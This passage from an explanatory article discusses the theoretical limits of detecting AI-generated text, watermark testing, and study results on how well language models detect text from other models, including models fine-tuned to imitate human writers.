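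The best possible test would also require knowing the distributions of both machine and human text, and nobody knows the one for human text. For a known model, *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) uses a result about the perplexity of long texts to set a threshold with a predictable miss rate, but the false positive rate still depends on how people write. The argument from text length therefore shows that a good test exists, but not that anyone can build it.

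### What the key changes

A watermark test isn't limited by how closely a model's text resembles human text, because the tester examines the text together with the key. Sadasivan and colleagues note that their upper bound on detection performance can be close to 1 for a watermarked model.

In the earlier example of a model that writes only 0 and 1, D would be 0 for a tester without the key if people also wrote 0 and 1 at random. But for 20-token texts paired with the key, the distance between watermarked and unrelated text would still be about 0.999999.

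Better models could still weaken watermarks if training makes their word choices more predictable, as instruction tuning already seems to do in creative writing. The same change would help passive tests.

### Are newer models harder to detect?

The theorem also implies that D is at least as large as the gap between any real test's power and its false positive rate on the texts tested, since power can't exceed the false positive rate by more than D.

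Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, provide suitable data. They gave 15 language models the same 1,000 writing tasks, mostly for texts of 150 to 300 words in plain prose. They then asked each of the 15 models whether a person or a machine had written each text, and did the same with 1,000 human texts. The table gives average error rates for three generations of models:

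| Models acting as detectors | Missed texts from 2023–early 2024 models | Missed texts from 2024–25 models | Missed texts from 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

Text from the newest models was harder to detect for both later generations of detectors, and the 2026 detectors missed it about twice as often as older text. But the choice of detector mattered far more than the age of the model that wrote the text, and detectors improved faster than text became harder to detect.

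Claude Opus 4.7's texts were the hardest to detect on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still classified 98.9% of texts correctly when half were human and half came from Claude. For each of the eight 2026 models, at least one detector had an accuracy of 98.6% or higher. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, that accuracy requires a D of at least 0.97.

These models were therefore far from the point where the theorem would rule out detection. However, the figure applies only to this collection. The human texts come from a public benchmark that the detectors may have seen in training, and any difference in format between the two sets of texts would also increase D.

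A detector can fail on text from a new model even if that text is no closer to human writing. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that detectors trained on essays from other GPT models generally struggled with essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini, while a detector trained on essays from all the models recognised each model's essays very well. This suggests that essays from the two newer models still had recognisable traces, which differed from those the older detectors were trained to find.

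Sometimes a trace even reverses direction. The detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) relies on machine text having unusually variable transitions between sentences. It was 89% accurate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92% accurate on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and it wrongly flagged 0.66% of human texts. GPT-5 was a problem because its transitions were unusually uniform, and adding its texts to the training data only partly helped. Em dashes have changed in a similar way, and some newer models use far fewer than people do. A test that flags only an excess of em dashes will miss these models, even though their em dash use still differs from that of human writers.

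The distance could also shrink from the other side, as people pick up words from models.

### Imitating one person

Nearly all of this evidence concerns prose that models write in response to ordinary requests. The theorem applies equally to a model trained to copy one person's writing. Its first premise is much more plausible in that case, because the training is meant to make the model's text match human text.

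*When Detection Fails* (2025) compares social media posts written by GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. When GPT-4o wrote posts from a topic alone, a classifier trained on similar posts recognised them with 99.9% accuracy. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human posts, accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points. Human readers' accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 53.9%, which is close to guessing. The posts were short, so each one offered little evidence.

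Asking a model to imitate a kind of writing is usually less effective than training it to do so. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitated weak school essays, its capitalisation errors would have revealed them as imitations.

A good imitation of one person's writing falls within the normal range of human writing, so comparing it with human writing in general may reveal nothing. The tester needs that person's earlier writing, and probably several of the suspect texts. If a detector is right about 70% of posts and its errors are independent, a majority vote across 11 posts is right about 92% of the time. But errors caused by the person's own style would repeat from post to post, as with the student's forty essays.
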